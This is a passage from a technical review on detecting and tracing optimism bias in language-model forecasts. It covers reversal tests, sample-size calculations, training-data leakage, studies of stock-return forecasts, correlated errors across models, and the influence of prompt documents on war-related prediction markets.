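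The hurricane scenarios were also weak because few people would wish for a direct hit, even if it might make them feel vindicated for evacuating. In the "desirable" version, the character had already paid to evacuate, which hints that the danger was serious. The ten runs of each prompt show how much a model's answers vary, but they still test only one scenario. All ten models date from early 2025 or before, so these results don't establish how current models behave.

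Liu and Kirshner (2024), in *The Futures Too Bright*, had earlier found something closer to a bias towards desirable outcomes without role-play. GPT-4 was markedly too positive when it predicted how individual people would fare, and less so when the researchers presented the same task and data as being about something other than a person. GPT-4 was too positive partly because it readily built encouraging stories out of descriptive details. Its excess optimism about people resembles the sympathy that may have kept prices too high in Manifold's markets on personal goals. GPT-4 is long out of date, but the comparison is still worth repeating. However, replacing the person also changes what a sensible forecaster would expect, because people, unlike most things, can respond to a bad result by working harder.

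A better reversal test would use evidence that doesn't state a probability, such as news summaries, accounts or weather records. It would use a hundred or more scenarios, with a few runs of each. The tester should first ask several people whether the added sentence ought to change the forecast, and discard any scenario where they say yes. The test would still not measure the size of the error in ordinary use. A model might ignore a conspicuous remark about a flood but still overestimate the success of product launches because it was trained on thousands of cheerful announcements.

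### Comparing forecasts with outcomes

To find out how hopeful a model is about real events, there is no way round using real outcomes. The procedure is:

1. Collect yes-or-no questions whose answers became known only after the model's release. Take all the questions from a source, or a random sample of them.
2. Have people who see neither the forecasts nor the outcomes rate how welcome a "yes" would be, from −1 to +1. Where groups want different things, as in an election, keep their ratings apart.
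3. Ask the model for probabilities, always with the same prompt.
4. Work out the signed error of each forecast, and estimate how it depends on the ratings.

The last step fits this equation to the data:

forecast − outcome = *α* + *β* × desirability + chance

Here *α* is the average error on a neutral question and *β* is the extra error when the outcome is fully welcome. A positive *β* means the model gives good outcomes too much probability compared with bad ones.

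The *α* term is needed because a model can overestimate the probability of "yes" whether or not "yes" is the welcome answer. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked three models about 568 resolved Metaculus questions. All three gave "yes" too much probability on average, by 11.8 points for GPT-4o, 7.1 for Claude Sonnet and 14.0 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Suppose a model has no preference for good news but adds 12 points to every "yes", and "yes" is the welcome answer to 80% of the questions. Averaging the errors in the probability it gives to the welcome answer would then show 0.8 × 12 − 0.2 × 12 = 7.2 points of apparent optimism.

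A model that is unsure may also hedge by pulling all its forecasts toward 50%. It might give a disaster 10% when the real chance is 2%, and a routine success 80% when the real chance is 90%. Both errors look like pessimism, but they are unrelated to whether the outcomes are desirable. As with market prices, the remedy is to compare welcome and unwelcome outcomes that were about equally likely, judging by the market price or a crowd forecast from the time.

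Even then, *β* measures only a correlation. Welcome events differ from unwelcome ones in subject, in how much people write about them and in how often they are delayed. A positive result therefore shows that the model is too optimistic, but not why. That may be enough for a user deciding how much to trust a sales forecast.

### How many questions it takes

The outcome of a single question is a very noisy measurement. Spiro found Brier scores between 0.21 and 0.25 on the questions whose answers the models were less likely to have seen. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, report 0.21 and 0.23 for two newer models on events after their training. The variance of the signed error is the Brier score minus the square of the average error. A reasonable round figure for that variance is 0.20, which gives a standard deviation of about 45 percentage points.

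Suppose we want to detect a gap between the average signed errors on welcome and unwelcome outcomes. By the usual standard, a test should find a real gap in four cases out of five while raising a false alarm in only one case out of twenty. For that, the gap has to be about 2.8 times its standard error. The number of questions needed in each group is then:

*n* = 2 × variance × (2.8 ÷ gap)²

For a gap of 3 points, that is 2 × 0.20 × (2.8 ÷ 0.03)², or about 3,500 questions per group. The table gives other cases, and its right-hand column applies to a stronger model or to easier questions.

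| Gap | Questions per group, variance 0.20 | Questions per group, variance 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 310 | 160 |
| 5 points | 1,250 | 630 |
| 3 points | 3,500 | 1,750 |
| 2 points | 7,800 | 3,900 |

The earlier figure of 800 questions per group for a 5-point gap in market prices was based on a less demanding standard. With that many questions, a real 5-point gap would reach statistical significance only about half the time.

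All these numbers hold only if the questions are independent. If the questions come in groups of ten, such as ten about one election, and the errors within a group have a correlation of 0.1, the number of questions needed rises from 3,500 to about 6,600.

Few archives are that large. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, gathered 1,646 resolved market questions from ForecastBench, covering about two years. Even if half of them had clearly welcome outcomes and half clearly unwelcome ones, the smallest gap they could reveal would be about 6 points. In practice, many outcomes would be neutral, and many questions would have closed before a given model's release.

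Using several models doesn't help much, because they tend to make similar errors on the same questions. In Spiro's study, errors had an average correlation of 0.77 between models, so averaging three models' forecasts would reduce the number of questions needed by only about 15%. Comparing a model's forecast with a market price instead of the outcome reduces the noise more, but it shows only whether the forecast is more optimistic than the price, which may itself be too optimistic.

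The reversal test takes far less work because it doesn't use real outcomes. If the difference between a model's forecasts for the welcome and unwelcome versions of a scenario has a standard deviation of 10 points, about 90 scenarios are enough to detect an average difference of 3 points. It makes sense to use the reversal test to detect small biases, and real outcomes to check that the model has no large ones in the field where people will use it.

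### When the outcome is in the training data

The model may have been exposed to the outcomes of old questions, which would otherwise be an easy way to reach 3,500. Such *leaked outcomes* make forecasts look better than they are and distort any measure of tilt.

Zhang and Stadie treat a leaked forecast as a blend of the honest forecast and the outcome. If the outcome has weight *w* in the blend, then:

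leaked forecast − outcome = (1 − *w*) × (honest forecast − outcome)

With *w* at 0.5, a 6-point tilt looks like a 3-point one, and the Brier score falls to a quarter of what it would be without leaks. Spiro similarly argues that leaks make estimates of bias conservative because they push forecasts toward the truth. This holds only if the leaks are spread evenly. Suppose a model adds 10 points to every "yes". If *w* is 0.5 for disasters, which the press covers heavily, and 0 for welcome events, the model's errors will be 5 points on disasters and 10 on welcome events, and the difference would look like wishful thinking.

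Zhang and Stadie trained two copies of a model on the same news-style documents, except that only one copy's documents stated how events turned out. One document per question was enough to produce a *w* of about 0.24, and 64 raised it to 0.42.

Telling a model to ignore what it learned after a given date only partly works. Li and colleagues told nine models to use only what they could have known before January 2023. The instruction left 52% of the gap in Brier score between events the models could have read about and events they couldn't. The use of later knowledge was also hard to detect from the models' written reasoning. Models trained to reason at length produced explanations with no visible trace of later knowledge 98.8% of the time, yet they had larger gaps than the other models.

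Eliseev and Seleznev (2026), in *Fake Date Tests*, used a simple test for the problem in economic forecasts. They gave each model the same interest rate, growth and inflation figures twice, dated 2005 in one prompt and 2030 in the other, and told it both times to ignore everything after 2002. A model that followed this instruction would make the same forecast for both dates, but none of the models they tested did.

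A different check is to ask the model for the outcome directly. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, gave a model only a company's name and a date, and asked it to say whether the share price went up or down that day, or that it didn't recall. They added the probabilities of "up" and "down". The total was well above zero for dates within the training period and fell almost to zero just after it. The same check would work for other questions, with "yes", "no" and "unknown" as the possible answers. It requires access to the model's probabilities for individual words, which not every provider offers.

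The most common check for leaked answers compares a model's accuracy before and after its training cutoff, the date its training data are supposed to end. Zhang and Stadie show that this check is unreliable. They tested five leading models only on questions that closed after the models' cutoffs, so no answer could have leaked, and split the questions into earlier and later ones. Four of the five did significantly better on the earlier questions, which an auditor would have read as a leak. A more likely reason is that a model has more background on the months just before its cutoff, and that background becomes outdated.

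They suggest either comparing the model with another that can't have seen the answers or looking for a sudden jump in accuracy at the cutoff, since background knowledge should fade gradually. When they looked for jumps by comparing models from different companies, none of four leading models had a significant one at its own cutoff. Comparing GPT-5.5 with forecasts that related models had made in real time did show a significant jump, of 0.078 on the Brier scale, though only 60 questions fell on one side of the date. The other results don't prove that those models hadn't seen the answers, because with the questions available, the method could miss jumps smaller than about 0.05 to 0.11.

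The safest course is to use only questions that closed after the model's public release, because stated cutoffs are less dependable. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of GPT-4o with an official cutoff of October 2023. When a prompt stated the cutoff as November, the model gave the correct date for a mid-November meeting between the American and Chinese presidents. The answer may have been a guess, since there had been talk of a visit, but a developer can also add newer material in post-training.

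Search tools can also leak outcomes, even when restricted by date. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" among pages from before December 2018 and got prominent results about the city's virology institute, which became famous only later. When testing for a tilt towards desirable outcomes, the simplest solution is to turn search off or give every model the same saved articles.

The choice of questions can also reveal the answer. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A tester collecting settled questions in 2025 could include this one only because she had died, since she would not have turned 100 until 2026. A bad outcome like this can settle a question early, while the good outcome can't be confirmed until the deadline. A set of questions settled early may therefore contain too many bad outcomes and make an unbiased model look too hopeful. Paleka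 and colleagues recommend keeping only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of the test.

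## Checking a model's financial forecasts

Finance is an obvious place to look for inherited wishful thinking. Much of what language models learn about the stock market comes from text by people who own or sell shares, and the market supplies thousands of outcomes a day to check forecasts against. But a model that keeps answering "buy" may have learned only that shares rise more often than they fall, which is easy to mistake for wishful thinking.

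### What to compare a "buy" with

A model can be right more than half the time without having any information about which shares will do well. Suppose 60 of 100 shares rise over a month and the other 40 fall. A model rates 90 of them "buy", and 54 of those rise. It rates the other ten "sell", and four of those fall. The model is right 58 times, but 60% of its "buy" shares rose, the same proportion as among all 100 shares (the *base rate*), and 40% of its "sell" shares fell, which also matches the proportion overall. Buying all 100 would have been right 60 times.

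The 90 buys still don't prove a bias. If every share had a 60% chance of rising, "buy" would be the best answer every time. As with the football fans' picks, a small difference in probability can become a large difference in yes-or-no answers. The model's probabilities would reveal more than its buy recommendations. If it had put the average chance of a rise at 75%, its estimate would have been 15 points too high. Even then, one month would prove little, because shares tend to rise and fall together.

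The most recent figures are in *Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?*, which tested models on 396 forecasts made between May 2025 and June 2026. GPT-5.6, Claude-Fable-5 and GLM-5.3 were among the models that predicted too many gains. GPT-5.6 predicted gains 69% of the time, although only 51% of the shares rose, and got the direction right in 78.2% of cases. Assuming it never forecast a return of exactly zero, these figures imply that in every 100 forecasts it predicted about 20 gains that turned out to be losses and only about two losses that turned out to be gains.

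This imbalance is hard to dismiss because the researchers kept only cases where the evidence available at the time pointed toward what later happened. But the models had no information about this selection. They also predicted moves that were much too small, typically 37–44% of the actual size, and such caution can lead to predicting a gain when a loss follows. For example, a forecaster might start from a normal half-year gain of 3% and add 40% of whatever change the latest news suggests. If the news suggests a 5% loss, the forecast is 3 − 2 = +1%. This forecaster would predict too many gains without any wishful thinking. Comparing forecasts for different periods would help test this explanation, since the normal gain over a single day is close to zero and should hardly affect the forecast.

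### Optimism from bare numbers

Chen, Green and colleagues (2025), in *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, had OpenAI's GPT-4o forecast share returns without company names, news or dates. They picked 50 months between 1926 and 2023 and, for each month, ten shares from companies ranging from small to large. They gave the model up to ten years of each share's monthly returns and asked it to forecast the next month's return. They also asked for a low figure that the actual return had a one-in-ten chance of falling below, and a high figure that it had a one-in-ten chance of exceeding.

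The average forecast was a monthly return of 2.0%. The past returns in the prompts averaged 1.38% a month, and the returns that followed averaged 1.12%. Over a year, these would compound to gains of about 27%, 18% and 14%. When the researchers asked for the average monthly return over the next ten years, GPT-4o's answers averaged 4.11%, which would compound to about 62% a year.

The forecasts were significantly higher than the past returns in the prompts. The difference between the forecasts and the actual returns could be chance (p = 0.11), because monthly returns vary so much. In an earlier version of the paper, Chen, Green and colleagues (2024) used 10,000 forecasts. Those averaged 2.2%, significantly higher than the actual returns of 1.15%.

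Fewer than 1% of the forecasts were negative, and this floor at zero explains part of the excess. Expecting a positive return from most shares is reasonable, but if a model raises its lowest forecasts and leaves the others unchanged, its average forecast will be too high. The floor can't be the whole explanation, because the median forecast was also too high.

Two other results don't look like the effect of hope. GPT-4o's high estimates were too low, and 19.3% of actual returns exceeded them when only 10% should have. The model left too little room for the enormous gains that shares occasionally make, which a hopeful investor might be expected to dwell on. Its forecasts also depended on the format of the data. They were above the past average when the researchers showed the last 12 months as a bar chart of returns, but below it when they showed a line chart of prices. The choice of chart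 moved forecasts by 1.76 percentage points, nearly three times the original excess. A steady preference for good news should persist whichever chart is used. People react to the format too, but in the opposite direction, so the model can't simply have copied them.

### Following the trend

Chen and colleagues also had GPT-4o rank the shares in 1,283 past contests from Forcerank, a website where people ranked ten shares by how well they would do the following week. The model saw each share's returns for the previous 12 weeks. The latest week's returns influenced its rankings more than ten times as much as those from the week before, compared with about three times for the human contestants. Actual returns tended to reverse slightly from one week to the next, so the shares the model ranked highly did somewhat worse afterwards.

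This is *extrapolation*, the expectation that a recent trend will continue. Both people and models do it, and it is different from desire. Extrapolation makes forecasts too high after a rise and too low after a fall, whereas someone who wanted shares to go up would be too hopeful in both cases, and might be especially inclined to believe that a losing share would recover. The model extrapolated about as much when the researchers relabelled the same numbers as changes in companies' cash flow.

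Extrapolation is easy to mistake for optimism in a rising market, when most recent returns are positive. To separate them, a tester can split the errors by whether the share had just risen or fallen. Extrapolation may also have added to the excess in the average return forecast. If the model extrapolates rises in full but never forecasts a return below zero after a fall, the errors won't cancel out. GPT-4o gave more weight to gains than to losses from the latest two weeks, which fits optimism slightly better than extrapolation. The human contestants gave more weight to losses, so the model probably didn't learn this by copying them either.

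Asking the model to avoid the bias achieved little. In a separate test, GPT-4o saw 12 months of returns for the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, and predicted whether the market would rise over the next six months. The researchers measured how strongly the latest month influenced the answer:

| Added instruction | Influence of the latest month |
|---|---|
| None | 9.17 |
| Choose an appropriate model for the data | 7.61 |
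| Summary of research on investors' extrapolation, with advice to consider a reversal | 6.21 |

The most specific instruction removed about a third of the effect. Similar instructions did not meaningfully reduce optimism about individual shares. Average forecasts were still 0.56 to 0.87 points above past returns, compared with about 0.6 without the instructions. GPT-4o could list extrapolation among investors' common mistakes when asked, so it had the relevant knowledge. *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning* (2026), which also found extrapolation in monthly share forecasts, tries retraining instead.

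Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave answers similar to GPT-4o's in the whole-market test, with correlations of 0.74 and 0.67. The researchers used only GPT-4o to forecast individual returns, so the evidence on average optimism and low upside estimates comes from that model alone. All three models are now well behind the best models.

An earlier study, *The Ghost in the Machine* (Bybee, 2023), suggested that models learn such habits from people. Bybee gave GPT-3.5 a random sample of 300 *Wall Street Journal* articles from each month between 1984 and 2021, and asked whether the news in each would make the S&P 500 rise or fall. The balance of its answers correlated with surveys from the same periods, at 0.35 for private investors and 0.59 for chief financial officers. Like the forecasts of the people surveyed, the model's were most optimistic after prices had risen,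 and returns tended to be lower after these optimistic forecasts. The model's answers matched the surveys about as closely for articles published after its training data ended, so memorized outcomes don't explain the match.

Bybee argues that text carries people's beliefs about how the world works, including mistaken ones, and that a model trained on enough of it will apply those beliefs to new cases. That is plausible, but the experiment can't show where the optimism came from. The investors were reading similar news, and even a model that had learned no views about the market could have produced optimistic forecasts from cheerful articles. The Forcerank experiment is better evidence that the habit comes from the model, because the prompt contained only numbers.

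### Three models that vote as one

Asking several models may not correct for one model's lean toward buying. For *Unanimously Bullish*, Zhang (2026) collected daily calls from Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on 24 large American-listed shares, mostly in technology companies, from February to November 2026. On 189 occasions, all three said "buy" or "sell" about the same share on the same day. All three said "buy" in 97.0% of these cases in calm markets, and in 95.6% when the Nasdaq-100 index had fallen over roughly the previous month.

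Zhang counted a call as an error if the price moved the wrong way over about a month, and found an average correlation of 0.96 between the models' errors. To show what this means for a vote, the paper converts the correlation, *ρ*, into an equivalent number of independent voters:

effective voters = 3 ÷ (1 + 2*ρ*)

The formula comes from the variance of an average. If three voters' errors are independent and each have variance *v*, their average has variance *v* ÷ 3. A correlation of *ρ* between each pair of voters' errors raises this to *v*(1 + 2*ρ*) ÷ 3. The formula gives the number of independent voters whose average would have the same variance. Three models count as three independent voters if *ρ* is zero, 1.5 if it is 0.5, and 3 ÷ 2.92, or 1.03, if it is 0.96. Adding models would barely help at 0.96, since even a hundred would count as only 1.04.

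The majority vote of the three models was right 59.9% of the time, almost the same as the average model. Three independent models of the same accuracy would have reached 64.9%. Agreement between the three models therefore gives a user little extra confirmation, because their forecasts are nearly the same.

The correlation is weaker evidence of a shared bias, because models that all answer "buy" for a share will all be right or all be wrong, however they reached that answer. Three careful forecasters who each put a share's chance of rising at 55% would also answer "buy" every time, and their errors would have a correlation of 1. To find a shared bias, a tester would have to get the models' probabilities and check whether they were too high for the same shares.

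The paper also leaves out "hold" answers. DeepSeek made 205 sell calls, 27.5% of its total, but in most of those cases at least one other model made no buy or sell call. If a "hold" from one model and a "sell" from another counted as disagreement, the three models would look less alike. Claude made the fewest sell calls, 20 out of 1,109, even though Cho and Koshiyama had labelled Anthropic's leading models pessimistic.

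The base-rate comparison gives a mixed answer:

| Calls | Right in calm markets | Right after a fall |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 48.1% | 62.8% |
| Gemini | 49.7% | 64.0% |
| DeepSeek | 55.8% | 62.1% |
| Unanimous buys | 61.9% | 69.0% |
| Base rate (proportion of prices that rose) | 53.2% | 61.9% |

In calm markets, Claude and Gemini did worse than someone buying these shares at random, but the unanimous buys beat the base rate both in calm markets and after a fall. That advantage could be luck, because there were only 97 unanimous buys in calm markets and 58 after a fall, and many of them covered overlapping weeks.

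Zhang worked alone, chose the shares, and added some of them during the study. The study covered nine months and one major sell-off, in which the Nasdaq-100 fell 19.7% between 7 October and 20 November. Anyone who bought just before the sell-off lost money, whether or not they were optimistic. The study is good evidence that these three models don't provide independent checks on each other, but it can't show how optimistic they are in general.

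### An apparent preference that was missing news

Two models' forecasts can also differ in a way that looks like favouritism. In *When LLMs Go Abroad*, Cao, Wang and Yi (2026) asked the American ChatGPT 4.1 and the Chinese DeepSeek R1 about 4,978 companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen. For each company, both models forecast the share price and earnings per share for 31 December 2024, about six months after their training data ended, and wrote a short description of the business.

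ChatGPT was more optimistic about Chinese companies than DeepSeek, the Chinese model. This is the opposite of what investors' tendency to favour their own country's shares might suggest. ChatGPT's price forecasts were higher by 2.4 yuan, about 12.5% of the average share price, its earnings forecasts were higher by 0.40 yuan, and its descriptions were more positive. The reported averages imply price forecasts of about 22.0 yuan from ChatGPT and 19.6 from DeepSeek, against an actual average of 19.3. ChatGPT's greater optimism about prices was not justified, since its errors were also 12.3% larger. The paper reports a larger gap in accuracy on earnings, 1.81 yuan a share, but this is hard to reconcile with forecasts that averaged less than one yuan.

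Cao and colleagues suspected that ChatGPT's training data included too little Chinese news. Over two years, the average company appeared in about 27 articles in the Chinese media they searched and fewer than two in the American media. The Chinese coverage contained more bad news than good, while the American coverage was slightly positive. A model that relied on American sources would therefore have missed mostly bad news.

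They tested this by changing what the models could read and which companies they were judging.

| Test | ChatGPT's price forecast minus DeepSeek's | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese companies, ordinary prompt | +2.42 yuan | Yes |
| Prompt in Mandarin | +1.52 yuan | Yes |
| Both models allowed to search the web | +0.53 yuan | Yes |
| Chinese news summaries in both prompts | −0.80 yuan | No |
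| American companies | −0.15 dollars | No |

With the Chinese news in the prompt, ChatGPT lowered its price forecasts by about 3.2 yuan, while DeepSeek's forecasts hardly changed. The gap in earnings forecasts also disappeared. Web search closed most of the gap, perhaps because searches return less relevant material than a prepared set of articles. The gap was also smaller for Chinese companies with shares listed in the United States, which receive more coverage in English. It was about 30% smaller for prices and 55% smaller for earnings.

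The disappearance of the gap does not by itself rule out wishful thinking. In the laboratory, people's wishes had less influence when the evidence was clearer, and a model's bias might likewise shrink when it has more information. The direction of the gap is better evidence against wishful thinking, because it depended on which news was missing. The researchers' estimates imply that ChatGPT's price forecast would be about 3 yuan higher than DeepSeek's when nearly all of a company's bad news was in Chinese sources, and about 0.7 yuan lower when nearly all of its good news was. A bias in favor of Chinese companies would not explain the lower forecasts in the second case.

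Cao and colleagues also invented 100 companies with Chinese-sounding names. Any wishful thinking should have been strongest here, where the models had no real information to limit it, but ChatGPT and DeepSeek gave similar forecasts. A test with 100 names could miss a small difference. The researchers also argue that the news must have been absent from ChatGPT's training data, because news the model had learned weakly would have closed only part of the gap. That doesn't follow, since a detailed prompt could also override a weak memory.

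Supplying the news brought ChatGPT's earnings forecasts down to DeepSeek's level, but both models' forecasts probably remained too high. DeepSeek's averaged about 0.77 yuan, while actual earnings averaged about 0.59. The excess could reflect a wishful bias common to both models or a disappointing year for Chinese companies. One forecast date isn't enough to distinguish these explanations.

American analysts may have moved in the same direction as ChatGPT. After its release in late 2022, analysts at US-based brokerages became more optimistic about Chinese companies' earnings relative to analysts based in China, by about 0.4% of the share price. As with the model, the shift was toward optimism where most of the bad news was in Chinese sources and toward pessimism where most of the good news was. Cao and colleagues call this only suggestive, because they don't know which analysts used AI, and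 other events, such as China dropping its strict Covid controls within weeks of ChatGPT's release, could have affected the two groups differently. The comparison with American companies only partly addresses this problem, because the shift there, though not statistically significant, was about 0.26% of the share price, more than half as large. If analysts did absorb the model's errors, their reports could carry those errors into the training data of later models.

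### Which findings could be inherited hope

None of these studies used a desirability-reversal test, so none demonstrates motivated belief. The strongest candidate is the part of GPT-4o's excess return forecast that neither extrapolation nor the floor at zero explains. But its source is unknown, and the pessimism that appeared with price charts is evidence against a constant preference. GPT-5.6 and its rivals also showed a real tilt toward predicting gains on those tasks, and caution may account for some of it.

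Extrapolation is more likely to be inherited, since people and models both do it, even when the model sees only numbers, but it isn't motivated. The unanimous "buy" recommendations are weak evidence of wishful thinking. Analysts have commercial reasons to recommend shares, so a model could have learned from their reports that "buy" is the usual answer, or it could equally have learned that shares usually rise. The gap between ChatGPT and DeepSeek is the clearest case against motivated belief, because missing news explains both its size and its direction.

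A small change to the experiment on bare numbers would test for desire more directly. One prompt could describe a series of monthly changes as the revenue from a product, and another could describe the same series as the cost of making it. A model that only extrapolates, or that avoids negative numbers, should give the same forecast for both. A model that leans toward good news should forecast higher growth for the revenue than for the cost. The tester would have to choose quantities that normally grow at similar rates, because otherwise a sensible forecaster would have good reason to treat them differently.

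## Finding where a model's tilt comes from

A tilt can enter a model's forecasts from pretraining text, post-training, documents in the prompt or the user, and each source needs a different remedy. Researchers can tell these sources apart by changing one at a time and asking the same questions again. A model's errors can match those of human forecasters almost perfectly even when neither has copied the other, so the resemblance alone doesn't show where the tilt came from.

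### Errors that match without copying

A forecast error is the forecast minus the outcome. When a model and a person answer the same questions, their errors are calculated from the same outcomes, so the errors are correlated. If both forecast 50% every time, both errors are −50 points when the event happens and +50 when it doesn't, so their correlation is exactly 1.

The forecasts don't have to be identical for this to happen. Suppose each forecaster picks random numbers around 50%, with a standard deviation of 15 points, and half of the events happen. The outcomes have a variance of 0.25 and each set of guesses has a variance of 0.0225, so the correlation between the errors is:

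0.25 ÷ (0.25 + 0.0225) = 0.92

Some of the 0.77 correlation that Spiro found between models' errors probably has this cause.

Subtracting one error from the other removes the outcome:

(model − outcome) − (person − outcome) = model − person

Researchers can average the difference between the model's forecasts and people's separately for welcome and unwelcome events. If the model is 3 points above people on welcome events and 3 points below them on unwelcome ones, it is more hopeful than they are. If the difference is about zero for both, the model has the same tilt as people, who may have none. Leaving out the outcomes also removes most of the noise. If the difference has a standard deviation of 15 points, about 400 questions per group are enough to detect a 3-point gap, compared with 3,500 when the test relies on outcomes.

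Comparing a model's tilt with human wishful thinking also helps identify its source. People's hopes influence their forecasts most when the evidence is evenly balanced, affect yes-or-no predictions more than stated probabilities, and push forecasts in the opposite direction when the forecaster's loyalties are reversed. We might expect a model that had absorbed those hopes to show at least some of the same features. Chen and colleagues note that describing any possibility explicitly also tends to raise its judged probability, so this effect alone may explain why a model overestimates welcome and unwelcome events alike.

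Scoring people and a model on the same events can make them appear to share a lean that neither has. Suppose 100 welcome events and 100 unwelcome ones all had an even chance, and by luck 45 of the welcome ones and 55 of the unwelcome ones happened. If a person and a model both forecast 50% for every event, both would look 5 points too high on good news and 5 points too low on bad news. Measuring the human lean on one set of events and the model's on another, unrelated set avoids this problem. Even then, a close match doesn't prove copying, because the same news may lead both to the same wrong conclusion. To show that human forecasts caused the lean, a tester has to change what the model is given to read or trained on.

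A sensible order runs from the cheapest change to the most expensive:

1. Ask each question with no documents, no search and no details about the user. If the tilt disappears, it came from the prompt.
2. Put the documents back one kind at a time, then add the user's hopes in opposite versions.
3. If the bare question already produces a tilt, ask the base model the same thing, where the developer has released it.
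4. Compare models that share pretraining but not post-training, and the reverse.
5. Train new models on text that differs only in what its writers wanted.

The effects may not simply add together, since a document that strongly affects one model can have almost no effect on another. Steps 1 and 2 therefore need repeating for every model in use.

### Crowd forecasts the model may have seen

A model can inherit a human lean most directly by copying a published forecast. Paleka and colleagues point out that many test questions come from forecasting websites, so people's forecasts for the same questions may be in the training data or the search results. On Manifold, for example, people had been betting since May 2023 on whether an AI would win at least a bronze at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, and explaining their reasoning. A model that matches the crowd on such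 a question may just be repeating the crowd's forecast. Two models with similar training cutoffs may also have been trained on different amounts of this material.

Models tend to stay near the market price when it is in the prompt. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) compared models with the market on events that did happen and found that most forecasts followed the price closely. Claude Sonnet 4 avoided very high probabilities even when the market was nearly certain. This is ordinary caution, though it could look like pessimism when the event is good news.

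A tester can measure this dependence by changing only the displayed price. If raising it by 10 points raises the forecast by 8, the model gives the price about 80% of the weight. Manifold overpriced personal goals by 4.4 points, which would add about 3.5 points to the forecasts of a model with that weight. A high weight can be reasonable, because a good price is strong evidence.

Copies stored in the weights are harder to detect. One approach is to turn search off, choose questions on which the crowd later changed its mind, and give the model the news that changed it. A forecast that stays close to the crowd's old figure suggests that the model is recalling it. Paleka and colleagues recommend scoring models on how much they improve on the crowd, and even giving them the crowd's past forecasts. A model that only copies would then show no improvement. This is a good way to rank forecasters,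 but tracing a tilt also requires a run without the crowd's figure.

### What documents add to a forecast

Khandoga, Kostiuk and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Propagation in LLM World Models*, changed the documents while keeping the model and the question fixed. They used 111 Polymarket questions about Ukraine from January 2025 to January 2026. Of these, 65 were about territory, such as whether Russia would control a given city by a given date, and 46 were about diplomacy. Models forecast each market's price up to seven days ahead under five conditions:

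- a description of the market and its prices so far
- the same, with a price chart
- the description and prices, with English-language news
- everything available in English, including the chart, the news, a war map and traders' comments
- all of that, with Ukrainian military sources added

Three of the models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5-mini, could not have had access to the outcomes. The table shows their average overestimate of the later price of a Russian capture, in percentage points.

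| Time ahead | Description and prices | All English material | Ukrainian sources added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | −0.3 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| 1 day | −0.2 | +0.1 | 0.0 |
| 3 days | +0.2 | +1.0 | +0.9 |
| 7 days | +2.0 | +3.4 | +3.2 |

At seven days, the English material added 1.4 points. The increase was statistically significant for Pro (2.4 points) and GPT-5-mini (1.4), but not for Flash (0.5). The Ukrainian sources removed 0.2 points, an improvement too small to distinguish from chance.

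These figures use the market price as the reference, which itself exceeded the actual outcomes by 3.5 points on average. Khandoga and colleagues write that English material brought the models' overestimate close to the market's, but the models' error is measured from the market price and the market's from the outcomes, so the two roughly add up. Measured against the outcomes, the models would have been about 7 points too high. The market's error is also uncertain, because only three of the 65 territorial questions resolved "yes". If the markets carried equal weight, two more captures would have reduced that error by about 3 points.

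Long-shot pricing may explain part of the market's error. Adding the market's 3.5-point error to the average outcome of 4.6% gives a typical price of about 8 cents, and Rivero-Wildemauwe found that buyers below 10 cents lost 19.3% of their money by one measure. A loss of that size would account for about 1.5 points of the error. Long-shot pricing could also explain some of the models' error before they read any news. If a price starts too high and falls as the deadline approaches, a model that expects it to stay the same will overestimate it, more so at seven days than at six hours.

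The price and its later fall are the same across the conditions, so they can't directly explain the extra 1.4 points. The documents must have caused them, though not necessarily through slanted wording. A long and vivid account of an unlikely event might raise its forecast probability whichever side the account favours, or extra material might make a model less confident and move its forecasts toward 50%. The diplomatic questions count somewhat against these explanations, since the English material did not make those forecasts worse. A better test would be to ask about equally unlikely Ukrainian advances, because vividness or lower confidence should raise those forecasts too, while pro-Russian framing should not.

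Khandoga and colleagues favour framing as the explanation, partly because of the language in the models' written reasoning. The phrase "advance into" appeared 77 times near Russia and never near Ukraine, and "if Russia succeeds" appeared 60 times with no equivalent for Ukraine. However, most of that imbalance would be natural in answers to questions about whether Russia will take a city. More lopsided language also didn't go with larger errors. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which the researchers included because its later training data covered the outcomes, used the most lopsided language, yet its forecasts from prices alone were only 0.35 points too high.

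They also report that when English material moved a forecast toward capture, the move was wrong 64–72% of the time, even for the model that knew the outcomes. They compare this with 50%, which is too low a baseline. Nearly all the cities held, so most prices had to fall eventually, and even random upward moves would usually have been wrong. For the same reason, the similar figure for Gemini 3.1 Pro is weak evidence that the text is at fault.

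As another check, the researchers reversed the wording and asked whether Russia would fail to capture the city. They conclude that wording did not cause the bias. But when Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers to the two versions contradicted each other, they did so in one direction 47 times as often as in the other, so wording clearly had some effect.

The results also suggest that the news is only part of the cause. Pro's average error was 3.5% larger than that of a forecast of no price change. It was 5.9% larger with news added and 15.5% larger with the full set of English material, so most of the increase came with the chart, the map and the traders' comments. The model also matters, because the same documents shifted Pro's forecasts about five times as much as Flash's, even though the two share training data.

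Wishful thinking probably doesn't explain the tilt from the English sources, since most were Western and presumably few of their writers hoped for a Russian advance. It is more plausible for the Ukrainian sources. These included 16 Telegram channels, some run by serving brigade commanders, and the researchers deliberately chose only Ukrainian perspectives. Those writers may have had better information, or they may have hoped the cities would hold. Either would lower forecasts of capture, and lower forecasts were more accurate in a year when few cities fell. In a year of rapid Russian advances, the same sources could make a model's forecasts worse.

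To find out whether a source affects a model's forecasts, a tester has to remove it, because citations alone don't show this. Forecasts that mentioned the Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, got the direction of the price right 50.9% of the time, compared with 61.8% for the others. But as Khandoga and colleagues acknowledge, the models may have cited it more often on harder questions.

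### Removing and faking an analyst's rating

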